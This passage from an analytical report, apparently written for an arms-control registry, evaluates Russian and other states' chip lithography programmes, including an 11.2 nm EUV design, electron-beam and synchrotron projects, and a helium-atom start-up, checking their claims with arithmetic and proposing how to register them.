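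Xenon is an inert gas, so it doesn't stick to mirrors. A simple nozzle with a continuous flow of gas would replace the droplet generator and its timing system. A compact solid-state laser would replace the carbon-dioxide laser. Ordinary filters could block its stray light, so the collector wouldn't need a grating and could reflect about 65% of the extreme-ultraviolet light. Chkhalo expects the whole machine to draw around 100 kW, compared with more than a megawatt for ASML's. But xenon absorbs some of the light it emits, and experiments have converted only 2–4% of the laser's energy into useful light, compared with 6% for tin. Fast ions from the plasma also wear away the mirrors and the nozzle.

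The new wavelength requires new mirrors. ASML's mirrors alternate layers of molybdenum and silicon, but silicon absorbs strongly at wavelengths below 12.4 nm. Beryllium can take its place: Lopatin, Luchin and colleagues (2024), in *Stand for testing extreme ultraviolet sensitive photoresists*, found that it transmits well down to about 11.2 nm. IPM RAS has made ruthenium-beryllium mirrors that reflect up to 72.2%, compared with a record of 70.15% for molybdenum and silicon. The small difference matters because the light reflects 12 times on its way to the wafer, counting the collector and the mask:

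(72.2 / 70.15)^12 ≈ 1.4

About 40% more light would therefore reach the wafer. However, IPM RAS measured the 72.2% reflectivity at 11.4 nm, which is slightly further from the edge of beryllium's transparent range than the proposed 11.2 nm. Beryllium is also toxic, and restrictions on handling it have kept it out of European scanners. IPM RAS has a separate laboratory for working with it.

Silicon's strong absorption would be useful in the photoresist, because only absorbed light exposes it. A 50 nm film of PMMA, a common resist polymer, absorbs 23% of 13.5 nm light. Chkhalo calculates that a silicon-based resist at 11.2 nm would absorb more, and assumes a gain of 1.2 times.

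The shorter wavelength also allows a simpler lens. By the resolution formula, an NA of 0.27 at 11.2 nm prints about the same detail as 0.33 at 13.5 nm. The lower NA allows smaller mirrors that are closer to spherical and so easier to polish. A much shorter wavelength would not help, because earlier research cited by Lopatin and colleagues found that output at around 6.6 nm would be 20 to 30 times lower than at 13.5 nm.

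### Checking the promised output

Chkhalo expects his scanner to expose 60 wafers of 300 mm an hour, and his figures are detailed enough to check this:

| | ASML NXE:3400C | IPM RAS design |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 21.5 kW | 3.6 kW |
| Laser energy converted to useful light | 6% | 3% assumed; 2–4% measured |
| Collector reflectance | 41% | 65% |
| Reflectance of each of the 10 other mirrors | 69% | 72% |
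| Mask reflectance | 66% | 70% |
| Light passing the gas that protects the source and collector | 57% | 80%, calculated |
| Relative absorption in the resist | 1 | 1.2, calculated |
| 300 mm wafers an hour | 160 | 60 |

Multiplying the factors in each column, with the mirror reflectance raised to the tenth power, gives the Russian design 36% as much useful light as ASML's. That corresponds to 58 wafers an hour, so the promised 60 follows from the assumptions.

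The assumptions are less certain. Russia's Institute of Applied Physics, the parent body of IPM RAS, has built an experimental laser with an average power of about 1 kW, and its developers are confident they can reach 2.4–3.6 kW. With the 1 kW laser and the lowest measured conversion efficiency, the same calculation gives about 11 wafers an hour, even if every mirror performs as planned.

### What exists and what is missing

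According to Chkhalo, IPM RAS has studied xenon sources for almost ten years and runs eight machines for coating mirrors. ASML used one of the institute's instruments for measuring EUV light as a reference when comparing sources. The institute also built a mock-up of a lithography machine for a wavelength of 13.5 nm, with a design resolution of 30 nm, and described it in a 2011 paper. That work gave the institute assembly experience, but the mock-up's mirrors would not work at 11.2 nm.

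Polishing is a harder problem than the preprint suggests. Chkhalo reports that IPM RAS can make a mirror accurate to 0.6–0.8 nm, as a root mean square, and considers this good enough because a sharp image allows an error of one fourteenth of the wavelength, or 0.8 nm. But that limit applies to the light after it has passed through the whole lens. A bump on a mirror shifts the reflected light by twice the bump's height, and the errors of several mirrors add up. If they are independent, the error allowed on each of n mirrors is:

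0.8 nm / (2 × √n)

This gives 0.28 nm for a lens with two mirrors and 0.16 nm for one with six. Chkhalo's figures appear to describe the mirror surface. If they do, accuracy would have to improve at least twofold for the two-mirror lens and nearly fourfold for the six-mirror lens.

Resists for 11.2 nm are at an earlier stage. IPM RAS and the university in Nizhny Novgorod have developed resists for 13.5 nm, but the advantage of silicon-based resists at 11.2 nm has so far only been calculated. Lopatin and colleagues describe a working stand for testing resists at 11.2 nm. A laser fires once a second at a jet of krypton, and a molybdenum-beryllium mirror focuses the light onto a spot of about 0.5 × 1.2 mm. The stand measures how much light a resist needs. It has no mask and does not form an image of a circuit, and its gas and mirror coating differ from those of the proposed scanner.

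Russia would also need to develop new masks, because it couldn't use those from the existing EUV industry. An EUV mask is itself a layered mirror, and those made for 13.5 nm contain silicon and would reflect little light at 11.2 nm. Even a defect buried inside the layers can spoil the reflection, so inspecting masks requires a microscope that works at or near the scanner's wavelength. IPM RAS has a prototype that works at 13.8 nm. The camera's pixels limit its resolution to 140 nm, although its optics should allow about 30 nm.

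Lee and Kuo report industry doubts on the same grounds in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*, and add that there is no evidence Russia can mass-produce EUV mirrors or powerful light sources. This assessment seems fair. The group has shown that it can make good individual components, but a scanner requires much more than that.

### The roadmap to 2037

In September 2025 a slide with IPM RAS's development plan appeared on the social network X. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* gives its three stages, the last of which actually ends in 2036:

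| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2026–2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 |
| Node | 40 nm | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | below 10 nm |
| Mirrors in the projection lens | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Exposure field | up to 3 × 3 mm | 26 × 0.5 mm | up to 26 × 2 mm |
| Overlay | 10 nm | 5 nm | 2 nm |
| Wafers an hour | over 5 | over 50 | over 100 |

The long, narrow fields of the later stages are probably the slits that a scanner sweeps across a larger area. They aren't directly comparable with the square field of stage 1.

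In the 2024 preprint, Chkhalo planned a six-mirror lens for the stage 2 machine. In the plan on the slide, IPM RAS has made stage 2 easier by using four mirrors and leaving the six-mirror lens to stage 3. It has also made stage 3 harder by raising the final machine's target from more than 60 wafers an hour to more than 100.

The finest resolution on the slide, which Tom's Hardware reports as a range from 65 nm to 9 nm, is also hard to reconcile with the preprint. Chkhalo's design prints 13 nm features with an NA of 0.27, which implies a k1 of 0.31. At the same k1, a 9 nm feature would need an NA of 0.39, higher than that of ASML's standard EUV scanner. The lens would lose the simplicity that was one reason for choosing the 11.2 nm wavelength. A chip process sold as "below 10 nm" doesn't need 9 nm features, so the numbers in the two documents may refer to different things.

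In 2022 the Institute of Applied Physics promised a 7 nm machine by 2028. On the new roadmap, the 40 nm stage ends in 2028, and machines for nodes below 10 nm come in 2033–2036. The target date for the most advanced machine therefore slipped by five to eight years in about three years. The newer plan is more believable because its first step is modest, but its later dates deserve little weight until IPM RAS completes that step.

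### Testing stage 1 by arithmetic

Even at five wafers an hour, the machine has to make nearly five exposures a second, because its field is only 3 × 3 mm. A 200 mm wafer has an area of about 31,400 mm², so covering it takes about 3,500 exposures.

A commercial EUV scanner makes exposures at a similar rate. Its full field is 26 × 33 mm, so a 300 mm wafer needs 80 to 100 exposures. At 160 wafers an hour, the scanner makes about four exposures a second. The Russian machine would expose 1/72 as much area an hour, but its stage would have to stop, settle and start again at least as often as ASML's.

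The result depends on the wafer size, which neither account of the roadmap gives. Chkhalo's preprint specifies 200 mm wafers for stage 2 and 300 mm for stage 3, but no size for stage 1.

| Wafer assumed for stage 1 | Exposures per wafer | Exposures a second at 5 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mm | about 1,960 | 2.7 |
| 200 mm | about 3,490 | 4.8 |
| 300 mm | about 7,850 | 10.9 |

The target looks achievable for 150 mm wafers, ambitious for 200 mm and implausible for 300 mm.

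The existing laser should be powerful enough for stage 1. It provides about 1 kW, and scaling down from Chkhalo's full design suggests that stage 1 would need only about 130 W, plus a margin for the time the wafer stage spends moving. The wafer stage is the harder part. At five wafers an hour, each wafer gets 12 minutes. If loading and alignment take two of those minutes, about 0.17 seconds remain for each exposure, including the time to move 3 mm and settle to within a few nanometres in a vacuum. Chkhalo claims only "some" competence in scanning systems at his institute. He expects Russian specialists in electric drives and interferometry to solve the problem, but he describes no finished stage.

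The small field also limits chip size, because a chip larger than 9 mm² would need several fields joined at the edges. The field is slightly smaller than the 3.2 × 3.2 mm field of the equipment that the Progress STP-350 replaced. Chkhalo describes the first stage as a way to test mirrors, resists and masks together. The stage 1 machine makes sense for that purpose, but not for making processors.

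### The Fillit demonstrator

In May 2026 MForum.ru (2026) reported that IPM RAS is carrying out a project called Fillit with support from the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian state fund for high-risk defence research. The project is meant to build a demonstrator of an EUV projection machine and confirm the main technical choices. Its more ambitious stated goals are chip dimensions on the level of ASML's EUV scanners and comparable output.

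MForum.ru describes the project as closer to research than to engineering development. IPM RAS had a working prototype of the light source and mock-ups of the main units, but there was no report of a complete machine. Fillit may be stage 1 of the roadmap under another name, since the timing matches, although its goals are closer to those of stage 3. An analyst should therefore avoid counting Fillit and the roadmap as two EUV programs, or treating the word "demonstrator" as evidence that one exists.

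The source of funding matters for a treaty because it affects how much outsiders can learn. The Ministry of Industry and Trade's contracts for the steppers left public records of tenders, acceptance certificates and penalties. A defence research fund has more reason to keep such records secret, so outsiders may learn less about Fillit as it gets closer to a working machine.

### Orel-7 and the synchrotron

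Orel-7 ("Eagle-7") is a proposal to use X-rays from SKIF, a new synchrotron near Novosibirsk. The 7 refers to a wavelength of 7 ångströms (0.7 nm), not to a 7 nm node.

The best evidence of the project's status is *I Конференция-семинар «Физические проблемы технологии рентгеновской литографии»* (ИФП СО РАН, 2026), the programme from the Institute of Semiconductor Physics in Novosibirsk for a seminar in February 2026. The organisers wanted participants to decide whether a lithography station was worth building. If so, participants were to identify the main scientific obstacles, lay the basis for a consortium, and estimate the cost and possible sources of money. Six days later, *В РФ создадут установку для преодоления технологического порога в электронике*, from the news agency TASS (2026), reported the university's claim that the project would take Russian industry past a "limit" of 28 nm.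 It described a trial machine at SKIF and similar equipment at a synchrotron in Zelenograd for working out industrial use. These plans were more specific, but TASS still called the project a "vision".

The very short wavelength doesn't by itself guarantee fine patterns. Ordinary lenses don't work at 0.7 nm, so synchrotron lithography has usually relied on shadow printing, with a full-size mask held just above the wafer. X-rays spread out in the gap, which gives a rough limit:

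smallest feature ≈ √(wavelength × gap)

With a gap of 10 micrometres between the mask and the wafer, the smallest printable feature is about 84 nm. To print 28 nm features, the operators would have to hold the mask about 1.1 micrometres above the wafer. The mask would also have to carry the 28 nm features at full size, whereas a stepper's mask carries an enlarged pattern. X-ray lenses might avoid the gap. The seminar included two talks on them, so the optical design was apparently still undecided.

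The light source, SKIF, has also been late. TASS reported that its start had been postponed from 2024 to the end of 2025, and then to the middle of 2026. As of June, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Навстречу "Технопрому"* (2026), SKIF planned to install its first wiggler, a magnet that makes the electrons emit X-rays, in the autumn, once the beam was circulating stably. A blog in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra, *Построили! В России готовы «СКИФ», свой фотолитограф и новая ракета* (2026), reports that SKIF opened in August. If that is right, SKIF opened before the wiggler was due to be installed, and its opening is not evidence that a lithography station exists.

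The only cost estimate for Orel-7 is 4.5–5 billion roubles, a little less than the contract price of the 130 nm stepper. The figure is weak, since it comes from Soha's *Nga nắm 'quân bài ORYeL-7 5 tỷ RUB'*, a promotional article from Vietnam that attributes it to Dmitry Shcheglov, one of the project's initiators. The article also gives 2026 as the year Orel-7 will start work, which is hard to believe because the project's supporters were still debating in February whether to build it.

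*The SKIF X–Techno Beamline Project* (2023) had already listed X-ray lithography among the uses of an earlier proposed station at SKIF. Even with a successful station, Russia would still lack most of the equipment a chip factory needs. MForum.ru's *В 2026 году в России может появиться фотолитограф нового поколения?* (2026) estimates that making chips below 28 nm takes about 100 kinds of equipment that Russia neither makes nor has imported.

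### ZNTC's 150 nm electron-beam machine

An electron-beam machine draws the pattern with a focused beam and needs no mask. CNews reported in July 2026, based on a transport tender, that ZNTC had built prototypes of such a machine for 150 nm patterns. ZNTC intends to use it to make photomasks and to draw circuits directly on silicon or other materials. In April, www1.ru had listed the machine as still in development.

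Kovalev, ZNTC's director, confirmed two prototypes, according to MForum.ru's *В России создана установка электронно-лучевой литографии (безмасочной) на 150 нм* (2026). One set of tests was due to end in autumn 2026, and a second set would then measure image accuracy and other technical parameters. The 150 nm figure is therefore a design target until ZNTC reports the second set of results. The wafer size is unpublished, but MForum.ru guesses 150 mm, perhaps with support for 200 mm.

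Direct writing suits small orders because the customer avoids the cost of a set of masks, but it is too slow for large orders. If the beam writes 100 million dots a second, each 150 nm wide, one layer of a 200 mm wafer would take almost four hours, because the wafer holds about 1.4 trillion such dots. Dots small enough to draw clean edges would take much longer.

The machine may matter more as a mask writer. Steppers typically shrink the mask pattern by a factor of four or five, so a 150 nm detail on the mask becomes 30–38 nm on the wafer. That is finer than the 130 nm stepper can print, which leaves room for the small corrections that mask designers add to a pattern. Features must also be placed accurately across the whole mask, and no published result covers that. If the tests go well, the machine would help Russia supply masks for its own steppers, which CNews' industry sources have said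 it has difficulty doing.

A November 2025 headline from MForum.ru named another Russian company, NPP ESTO, as the developer of a 150 nm electron-beam machine. The two companies could be partners on one machine or have separate projects. Anyone compiling a registry should find out which is true before making two entries.

### The multi-beam proposal

Using many electron beams at once would overcome the main drawback of direct writing, its slowness. In August 2026 CNews, citing the newspaper Izvestia, reported that a Russian team led by Evgeny Givargizov had finished research for such a machine. It would expose a wafer in five to seven minutes, about 3,000 times faster than the one and a half to two weeks a single beam takes. The team has made arrays of sharp emitter tips, 1.5–2 nm in radius, that each act as a separate electron source. According to Givargizov, foreign machines split a single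 beam with a complicated set of mirrors and shutters, so the Russian approach should be simpler and cheaper. The team has a design for the machine and expects to have a first prototype, for chips from 350 nm down to a few nanometres, in about three years.

The announcement gives no wafer size and no pixel size, but reasonable assumptions show what the machine would have to do. A 200 mm wafer contains about 3.1 × 10^14 pixels measuring 10 × 10 nm. If each pixel takes one bit, for beam on or beam off, then writing the wafer in six minutes requires:

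3.1 × 10^14 bits / 360 seconds ≈ 0.9 terabits a second

The claimed single-beam writing time supports the choice of 10 nm pixels. To write the same wafer in one and a half to two weeks, one beam would have to write about 260–350 million pixels a second, which is believable for a fast beam. The proposed machine would then need around 3,000 beams working at that speed.

Modern data-centre links can carry close to a terabit a second, so the total data rate isn't impossible. It is harder to deliver the right part of the stream to each of 3,000 beams and switch each beam on and off about 300 million times a second without disturbing its neighbours. Sharp emitter tips don't solve that problem, and the report describes no switching system.

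The finest target, a pattern of a few nanometres, is much further away because it would need 2 nm pixels, which raise the data rate 25 times to about 22 terabits a second. With 100 nm pixels, enough for 350 nm chips, the rate falls to about 9 gigabits a second, so the machine could be useful for old kinds of chip long before it could print advanced ones in minutes. Givargizov's team says that the resist, rather than the electron source, now limits resolution. That may be true of a single line in a laboratory, but it doesn't address speed.

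### One scale for all the projects

A registry needs a consistent way to compare these projects with the steppers. Five levels are enough:

- **Concept:** there are documents or calculations, but no hardware made for the machine.
- **Laboratory part:** at least one essential component works on its own.
- **Demonstrator:** a complete chain, from source to wafer, prints a pattern, however slowly.
- **Prototype:** a whole machine exists, built under a development contract to prove the design.
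- **Serial machine:** the maker is building or has built it for a paying customer.

The level should describe the complete machine, since a project with one excellent mirror and no stage can't print anything.

| Project | Level in autumn 2026 | Evidence needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Progress STP-350 | Serial machine; first delivery due in December | Already at the top level |
| 130 nm stepper | Prototype | A signed order and the start of a customer's machine |
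| ZNTC's 150 nm electron-beam machine | Prototype; image accuracy not yet reported | A signed order and the start of a customer's machine |
| 11.2 nm EUV machine, including Fillit | Laboratory part | A mask pattern printed through a complete 11.2 nm optical system |
| Multi-beam electron machine | Laboratory part | A pattern written with many separately switched beams |
| Orel-7 | Concept | A working component made for the station |

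The treaty's definitions would determine which of these projects inspectors see. If the text defined EUV as light of 13.5 nm, it would miss a machine working at 11.2 nm, so a range of wavelengths is safer. If it covered only steppers and scanners, it would leave out both electron-beam machines, one of which already exists. The registry would also need to list Orel-7's exposure station separately from the synchrotron. The ring is too large for an inspector to overlook, but SKIF serves many kinds of research, and its operators could add a lithography station later without changing the outside of the building.

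## Lithography programs in other states

When ZNTC finished its 350 nm stepper, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, claimed that fewer than ten countries could build such equipment, according to The EurAsian Times' *Russia’s Achieves Big Breakthrough In Microchip Manufacturing; Seemingly Unimpressive But Strategically Vital*. Whether he was right depends on which machines count. Public reports from India, South Korea, Taiwan, Iran and Norway show no program to build a stepper or scanner for ordinary chip production. Some of these states build other exposure machines, which readers of news reports could mistake for steppers.

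A state may be developing projection machines, hosting a start-up with a new patterning method, making key parts such as lasers and lenses, or only operating imported machines. Some states fit more than one of these descriptions, and a registry needs different records for each.

### Planar and Carl Zeiss Jena

The Soviet bloc is the clearest historical case of a program to build projection machines outside the main supplier countries. Planar, the Minsk company that now builds much of the Russian steppers' hardware, reached 500 nm in 1992, according to *Mất 4 năm và 7,5 tỷ ruble, Nga vừa ra lò máy*, an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. The Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991, so most of the work was probably done before then.

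The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives dates for comparable machines that used the 365 nm i-line:

| Year | Machine | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Nikon NSR-1010i3 | 800 nm |
| 1986 | GCA 8500DSW (United States) | 700 nm |
| 1992 | Planar | 500 nm |
| 2025 | Progress STP-350 | 350 nm |

Established makers began developing 500 nm i-line steppers after a suitable photoresist appeared at the end of the 1980s, so Planar was probably only a few years behind on resolution. It may have been further behind on light sources, because Nikon and ASML had developed steppers with 248 nm lasers by the late 1980s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *KrF excimer laser step-and-scan exposure system*.

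The same history describes i-line steppers, which have a limit of 350 nm, as the key equipment of the 1990s. ZNTC and Planar finished a machine of that class in 2025, about 30 years late, so most of the lag seems to have developed after 1992. Imports probably contributed, since Russian chipmakers came to rely on ASML equipment and had less reason to order from Planar in Minsk. But the estimate of the early lag comes from a single secondary source, which doesn't specify whether Planar's 500 nm machine was a prototype or in factory use.

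All of these makers needed more than a good lens, and an isolated state has to make progress in chemistry as well as optics. Nikon had its i-line stepper in 1984, but no sensitive resist existed for that light, so factories making 800 nm chips mostly used steppers with 436 nm light. GCA's machine had an NA of 0.35, which gives a k1 of 0.67 in the resolution formula. The Nikon 350 nm stepper used for comparison with the Russian machine has an NA of 0.45 and a k1 of 0.43. Resolution improved twofold from the GCA machine to the Nikon. The lens contributed a factor of 1.3, and the lower k1, which reflects resist, masks and illumination, contributed a factor of 1.6.

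Carl Zeiss Jena, the East German optics company, also built steppers and electron-beam machines. Its lag needs a separate estimate, based on its own delivery records, because the two companies had different lenses and customers.

According to CafeF, Planar produced a stepper called the EM-5784 in 2017, and ZNTC developed the Progress STP-350 directly from it. A registry should therefore cover former makers as well as active ones, including any drawings, test benches and unfinished machines they still hold. A state with an active program should declare each machine from the prototype onward, along with the development contract and the suppliers of its lens, light source and wafer stage.

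### Machines that sound like steppers

South Korea's chipmakers buy their EUV scanners from ASML. In 2019 ETNews described a new Korean company, ESOL, as a challenger in the EUV lithography market. SEMICON Korea's *Byung Gook Kim*, a profile of ESOL's founder, later called the company the world's fourth supplier of EUV production tools. ESOL earned that description by delivering a system for examining EUV masks, but someone compiling a registry could easily mistake the company for a scanner maker.

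ESOL has also built an exposure machine called EMiLE, a table-top unit for developing EUV photoresists, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. It works by interference. Where two beams of EUV light cross, they form a regular pattern of bright and dark stripes, which the resist records. If each beam arrives at an angle θ from the vertical, the width of a line is:

line width = wavelength / (4 × sin θ)

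At a wavelength of 13.5 nm, beams tilted by only 15 degrees produce lines of 13 nm, as fine as those from ASML's standard EUV scanner. But this interference prints only repeating lines or dots. Small chemical companies can use it to test resists without a scanner, but it can't print a processor. A registry that recorded only wavelength and resolution wouldn't distinguish EMiLE from a machine that makes AI chips. It should also record whether a machine can print an arbitrary pattern.

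Kang (2023), in *ESOL to showcase prototype Gen 2 EUV equipment this year*, reported that ESOL had raised 35 billion won the year before. Chen and Chen, in *South Korea's ESOL secures funding to challenge EUV supply chain dominance*, reported a further 74 billion won ($54.1 million), about three-quarters of the contract price of Russia's 130 nm stepper. ESOL is known to have sold only inspection equipment. Jang (2021), in *E-SOL supplies EUV pellicle transmittance measurement system*, reported that a South Korean chipmaker had installed one of its instruments on a production line that year to measure pellicles, the thin films that protect EUV masks.

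According to Asia Economy's *Wonju City Opens the Future with Cutting-Edge EUV Industry*, ESOL signed an agreement to invest 50.5 billion won in its next project, a compact synchrotron and facilities for EUV inspection equipment. The project deserves an occasional check because a synchrotron built for inspection could later supply light to an exposure station, as SKIF could in Russia. The agreement doesn't show that ESOL intends this.

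Other Korean machines print patterns without a mask. In 2021 the Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials, a state institute, announced the country's first laser writer in the 400 nm class (Kim, *Successful Localization of 400nm-Class Ultra-Fine Laser Semiconductor Processing Equipment*). Its resolution is close to that of the Russian Progress STP-350 stepper, but it is much slower because it draws the pattern point by point. A 200 mm wafer holds about 200 billion spots of 400 nm. Even at 10 million spots a second, one layer would take more than five hours, whereas the stepper is supposed to expose 43 wafers an hour.

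Philoptics, a Korean company, already has customers for a faster type of maskless machine. An array of tiny movable mirrors forms the pattern, and a camera finds marks on the back of the wafer to align the two sides. *Philoptics wins more orders for DI exposure machine used in chip production* (Lee, 2021) reports repeat orders. EV Group, in Austria, sells a maskless machine for joining several chips in one package and claims up to five times the throughput of its previous model. Both companies are at a later stage than ZNTC's 130 nm project, but their machines do different work from a stepper that prints transistors.

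Names can mislead in other ways. In Taiwan, Shy has described a "wafer stepper" that has no projection lens and so would print with the mask touching the wafer or just above it. Asia Economy's *Equipment Monopolized by Japan with a 90% Market Share* calls the Korean company Semes a producer of immersion equipment for 193 nm lithography, but Semes makes the machine beside the scanner that coats and develops the wafer, not the scanner itself.

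Iran makes simpler tools. nano.ir's catalogue entry *Desktop Lithography System* (2020) describes a unit for micrometre patterns, with a heater and a vacuum chuck that holds the wafer. The instructions warn against moving the unit while the heater is hot, which suggests that it is small enough to move. In February 2026 the technology director of an Iranian company said that his company made photolithography, deposition and etching equipment for sensors and other small devices, according to ANA's *Iranian Knowledge-Based Company Advances Micro-Nano Technologies for Medical and Aerospace Applications* (2026). He gave no resolution, and the article does not name the company or any chipmaker that uses its machines.

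If the Iranian machines print by shadow, as simple laboratory tools usually do, the gap between mask and wafer limits how small a feature they can print. With 365 nm light and a gap of 10 micrometres, the formula for shadow printing gives a smallest feature of about 1.9 micrometres. That is fine enough for the lower tier of American export controls, which begins at 2.5 micrometres, but more than five times the smallest feature the Progress STP-350 can print.

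A registry could exclude most of these machines with two thresholds, one for the smallest arbitrary pattern a machine can print and another for the wafer area it exposes per hour. The output threshold would also have excluded the first EUV prototype, which took 23 hours to expose a wafer, so slow machines with very fine resolution belong on a separate watch list.

### Lace Lithography's atom beam

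The Norwegian company Lace Lithography wants to print chips with helium atoms instead of light. Bodil Holst, a physicist at the University of Bergen, founded it with her former doctoral student Adrià Salvador Palau. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, gives 2022 as the founding year, while Optica's *Bodil Holst* gives 2023.

Cherney and Nellis report for Reuters that Lace's beam is 0.1 nm across, about the width of a hydrogen atom. They compare this with ASML's 13.5 nm, which is the wavelength of EUV light, not the width of a beam. A summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, *Microsoft-backed start-up raises $40 million for helium atom beam lithography*, restates the comparison as a beam "135 times narrower" and says that atoms have no diffraction limit.

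Atoms do diffract, but at a much shorter wavelength:

wavelength = Planck's constant / (mass × speed)

For a helium atom moving at 1,000 metres a second, this gives 0.1 nm, so the published figure may be a wavelength. A 0.1 nm wavelength doesn't mean that the machine could print 0.1 nm features. The company itself claims only features up to ten times smaller than today's, according to The Next Web's *Lace raises $40M to replace chip-making light with helium atoms* (2026).

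The technique uses metastable helium atoms, which carry extra energy and release it when they hit a surface. This energy can change the resist without a fast beam that would damage it. The atoms pass through openings in a mask. The edges of the openings weakly attract the atoms (the dispersion force) and affect their paths, so the mask's design has to account for this. eeNews Europe's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* gives a target feature size of 2 nm.

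The mask is one likely difficulty. If it worked by simple shadow printing, a 2 nm feature would require a gap of only 40 nm between mask and wafer. A mask that used diffraction to form the image could sit further away, but would be harder to design and make.

Speed is another problem. Suppose that each 2 × 2 nm spot needs 100 atoms, enough to keep random variation to about 10%. A 300 mm wafer has about 1.8 × 10^16 such spots. Exposing half of them would take 9 × 10^17 atoms, and at 100 wafers an hour the source would have to deliver:

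9 × 10^17 atoms / 36 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^16 atoms a second

All of these atoms would have to reach the wafer in the right state, and the beam would also have to carry the atoms that the mask blocks. The reports on Lace's funding give neither a beam intensity nor an hourly output, so they don't show how close the company is to meeting this requirement.

Lace has raised far more money than the research behind it cost:

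| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | EU grant for the earlier NanoLACE project | €3.36 million |
| July 2023 | Seed investors | about €450,000 |
| December 2023–November 2026 | EU grant for the FabouLACE project | €2.5 million |
| March 2026 | Series A investors | $40 million |

RadioLocman's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* gives the two earliest funding amounts. van Gerven (2026), in *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho*, gives the latest round in euros, but the other reports agree that it was in dollars. The investors include Microsoft's venture fund and Nysnø Climate Investments, which the Norwegian state owns. Because of that stake, a ministry could obtain information about Lace for a declaration, although Lace is not a state program in the way that ZNTC's contracts are.

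CORDIS describes Lace's technology as a proof of concept. The EU project is meant to produce a prototype, which the Belgian research centre imec will help validate. In March 2026, according to van Gerven, Lace was still planning the move from experimental setups to industrial systems. On the scale used for the Russian projects, its technology ranks as a laboratory part. Lace aims to have a test tool in a pilot factory by 2029 and to reach the market by 2031. Intel accepted Lace into a start-up program, but no report names a chipmaker that uses its technology.

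Lace would fall outside any definition based on the wavelength of light. A registry should define lithography by what a machine does to the wafer, whether it uses light, electrons or atoms. For a start-up at this stage, it would be enough to state each year where the equipment is, the finest pattern it has printed and over what area. The start-up could be required to register machines starting with its first complete demonstrator. Start-ups can move or be sold, so the obligation should pass to any new owner or host state.

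### States that make key parts

A state can be essential to lithography without assembling any machines, and Germany is the main example. ZEISS makes ASML's optics, and Trumpf makes the lasers that hit 50,000 droplets of tin a second in its EUV machines, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML agreed to buy in 2012 for €1.95 billion, as DIGITIMES reported.

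The number of projection lenses delivered limits how many machines a maker can have built. For instance, if ZEISS had supplied 50 projection lenses and ASML had declared 45 scanners, inspectors would need to find the other five lenses in stock, under repair or on their way to a factory. Light sources and stages allow similar checks, though spares complicate the count.

Taiwan also supplies the lithography industry. ASML was increasing its orders for Taiwanese components in 2012, and Gudeng, a Taiwanese company, makes the protective pods that carry EUV masks, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged EUV*. Pods are far less useful for counting scanners, because one scanner uses many masks and a factory can buy extra pods. A registry should therefore limit reporting to parts that a builder needs in small, predictable numbers and can't easily replace. Reports on those parts would also help inspectors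 follow a domestic program that buys parts abroad.

### States that import their machines

India is spending heavily on chips, but its first commercial chip factory will use foreign lithography machines. Tata Electronics is building the factory at Dholera in Gujarat and has licensed the chipmaking process from the Taiwanese company PSMC. In 2026, Tata signed a memorandum of understanding with ASML for the lithography equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to equip India’s first commercial chip fab*. *India’s Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing—and ASML Is Taking Notice* (Bhandari, 2026) presents the agreement as a sign of commercial progress. Because a memorandum isn't an order, a registry should wait for a purchase contract or delivery before listing any machine.

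The planned Indian factory would process 50,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, at nodes that include 28 nm. If each wafer needs 40 exposures and each machine handles 200 wafers an hour, the factory needs about 14 machines running continuously, and more in practice. One Russian estimate puts Russia's entire demand for 130 nm steppers at 15 to 25 machines, the low end of which is close to what this one factory needs. India's machines would also be far more capable, since 28 nm chips normally require immersion scanners for their finest layers. A state that builds no lithography machines can therefore matter more for AI chip output than one that does.

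India might eventually build some chipmaking equipment. Global Sources' *India attracts global semiconductor equipment makers amid ambitious Semicon 2.0 push* reports that the government has approved 1.275 trillion rupees (about $13.2 billion) for the Semicon 2.0 program, which covers equipment as well as chips, and that several foreign suppliers are considering local production or assembly. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *Tata Electronics-ASML tie-up signals India's semiconductor ambitions are moving beyond assembly* (2026) calls the domestic equipment industry underdeveloped. IIT Jodhpur's *Lithography Tools* lists a double-sided mask aligner from an American company, even though a mask aligner is much simpler than a stepper. If a foreign supplier assembled machines in India, the registry could still check them against the supplier's serial numbers.

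Taiwan has the world's most important chip factories but relies on imported steppers and scanners. Jiang (2026), in *Semiconductors fuel rapid growth in this industry*, reports that the government plans to spend at least another NT$5 billion over five years on the chip equipment industry, but the announcement mentions no Taiwanese scanner.

Imported machines leave unexpectedly detailed records. In May 2001 a Taiwanese national laboratory (NDL) sent staff to the United States for two weeks to learn to operate a Canon i-line stepper. Their trip report, *赴美接受 Canon FPA 3000 i5+ I-line步進機訓練課程*, names the model and explains why the laboratory was buying it. An inspector could still use the report 25 years later to ask where the machine went.

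Second-hand sales make this kind of tracing necessary. In July 2026 NSRC, a South Korean company, won a $1.1 million order from a Taiwanese factory for refurbished i-line equipment (Shin, 2026, *'Aroot Co., Ltd. Subsidiary' NSRC Wins $1.1 Million Order for Lithography Equipment*). ZNTC asks about $5 million for a new machine of roughly the same class. A state that can buy refurbished steppers therefore has little commercial reason to develop its own, which helps explain why the best-documented effort outside China is in a country under sanctions. Refurbishers should have to report every sale by serial number, along with any change to the lens, light source or overlay.

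### When no program is reported

The lack of reports about a program is informative only if a program would probably have produced some. If p is the chance of a program before the search, and r is the chance that a thorough search would find an existing one, then the chance that remains after finding nothing is:

p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

The numbers below are illustrative. They start from a 10% chance for each state and show how much depends on its openness:

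| State | Assumed chance of finding an existing program | Chance remaining if a thorough search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| India | 95% | 0.6% |
| Iran | 60% | 4% |
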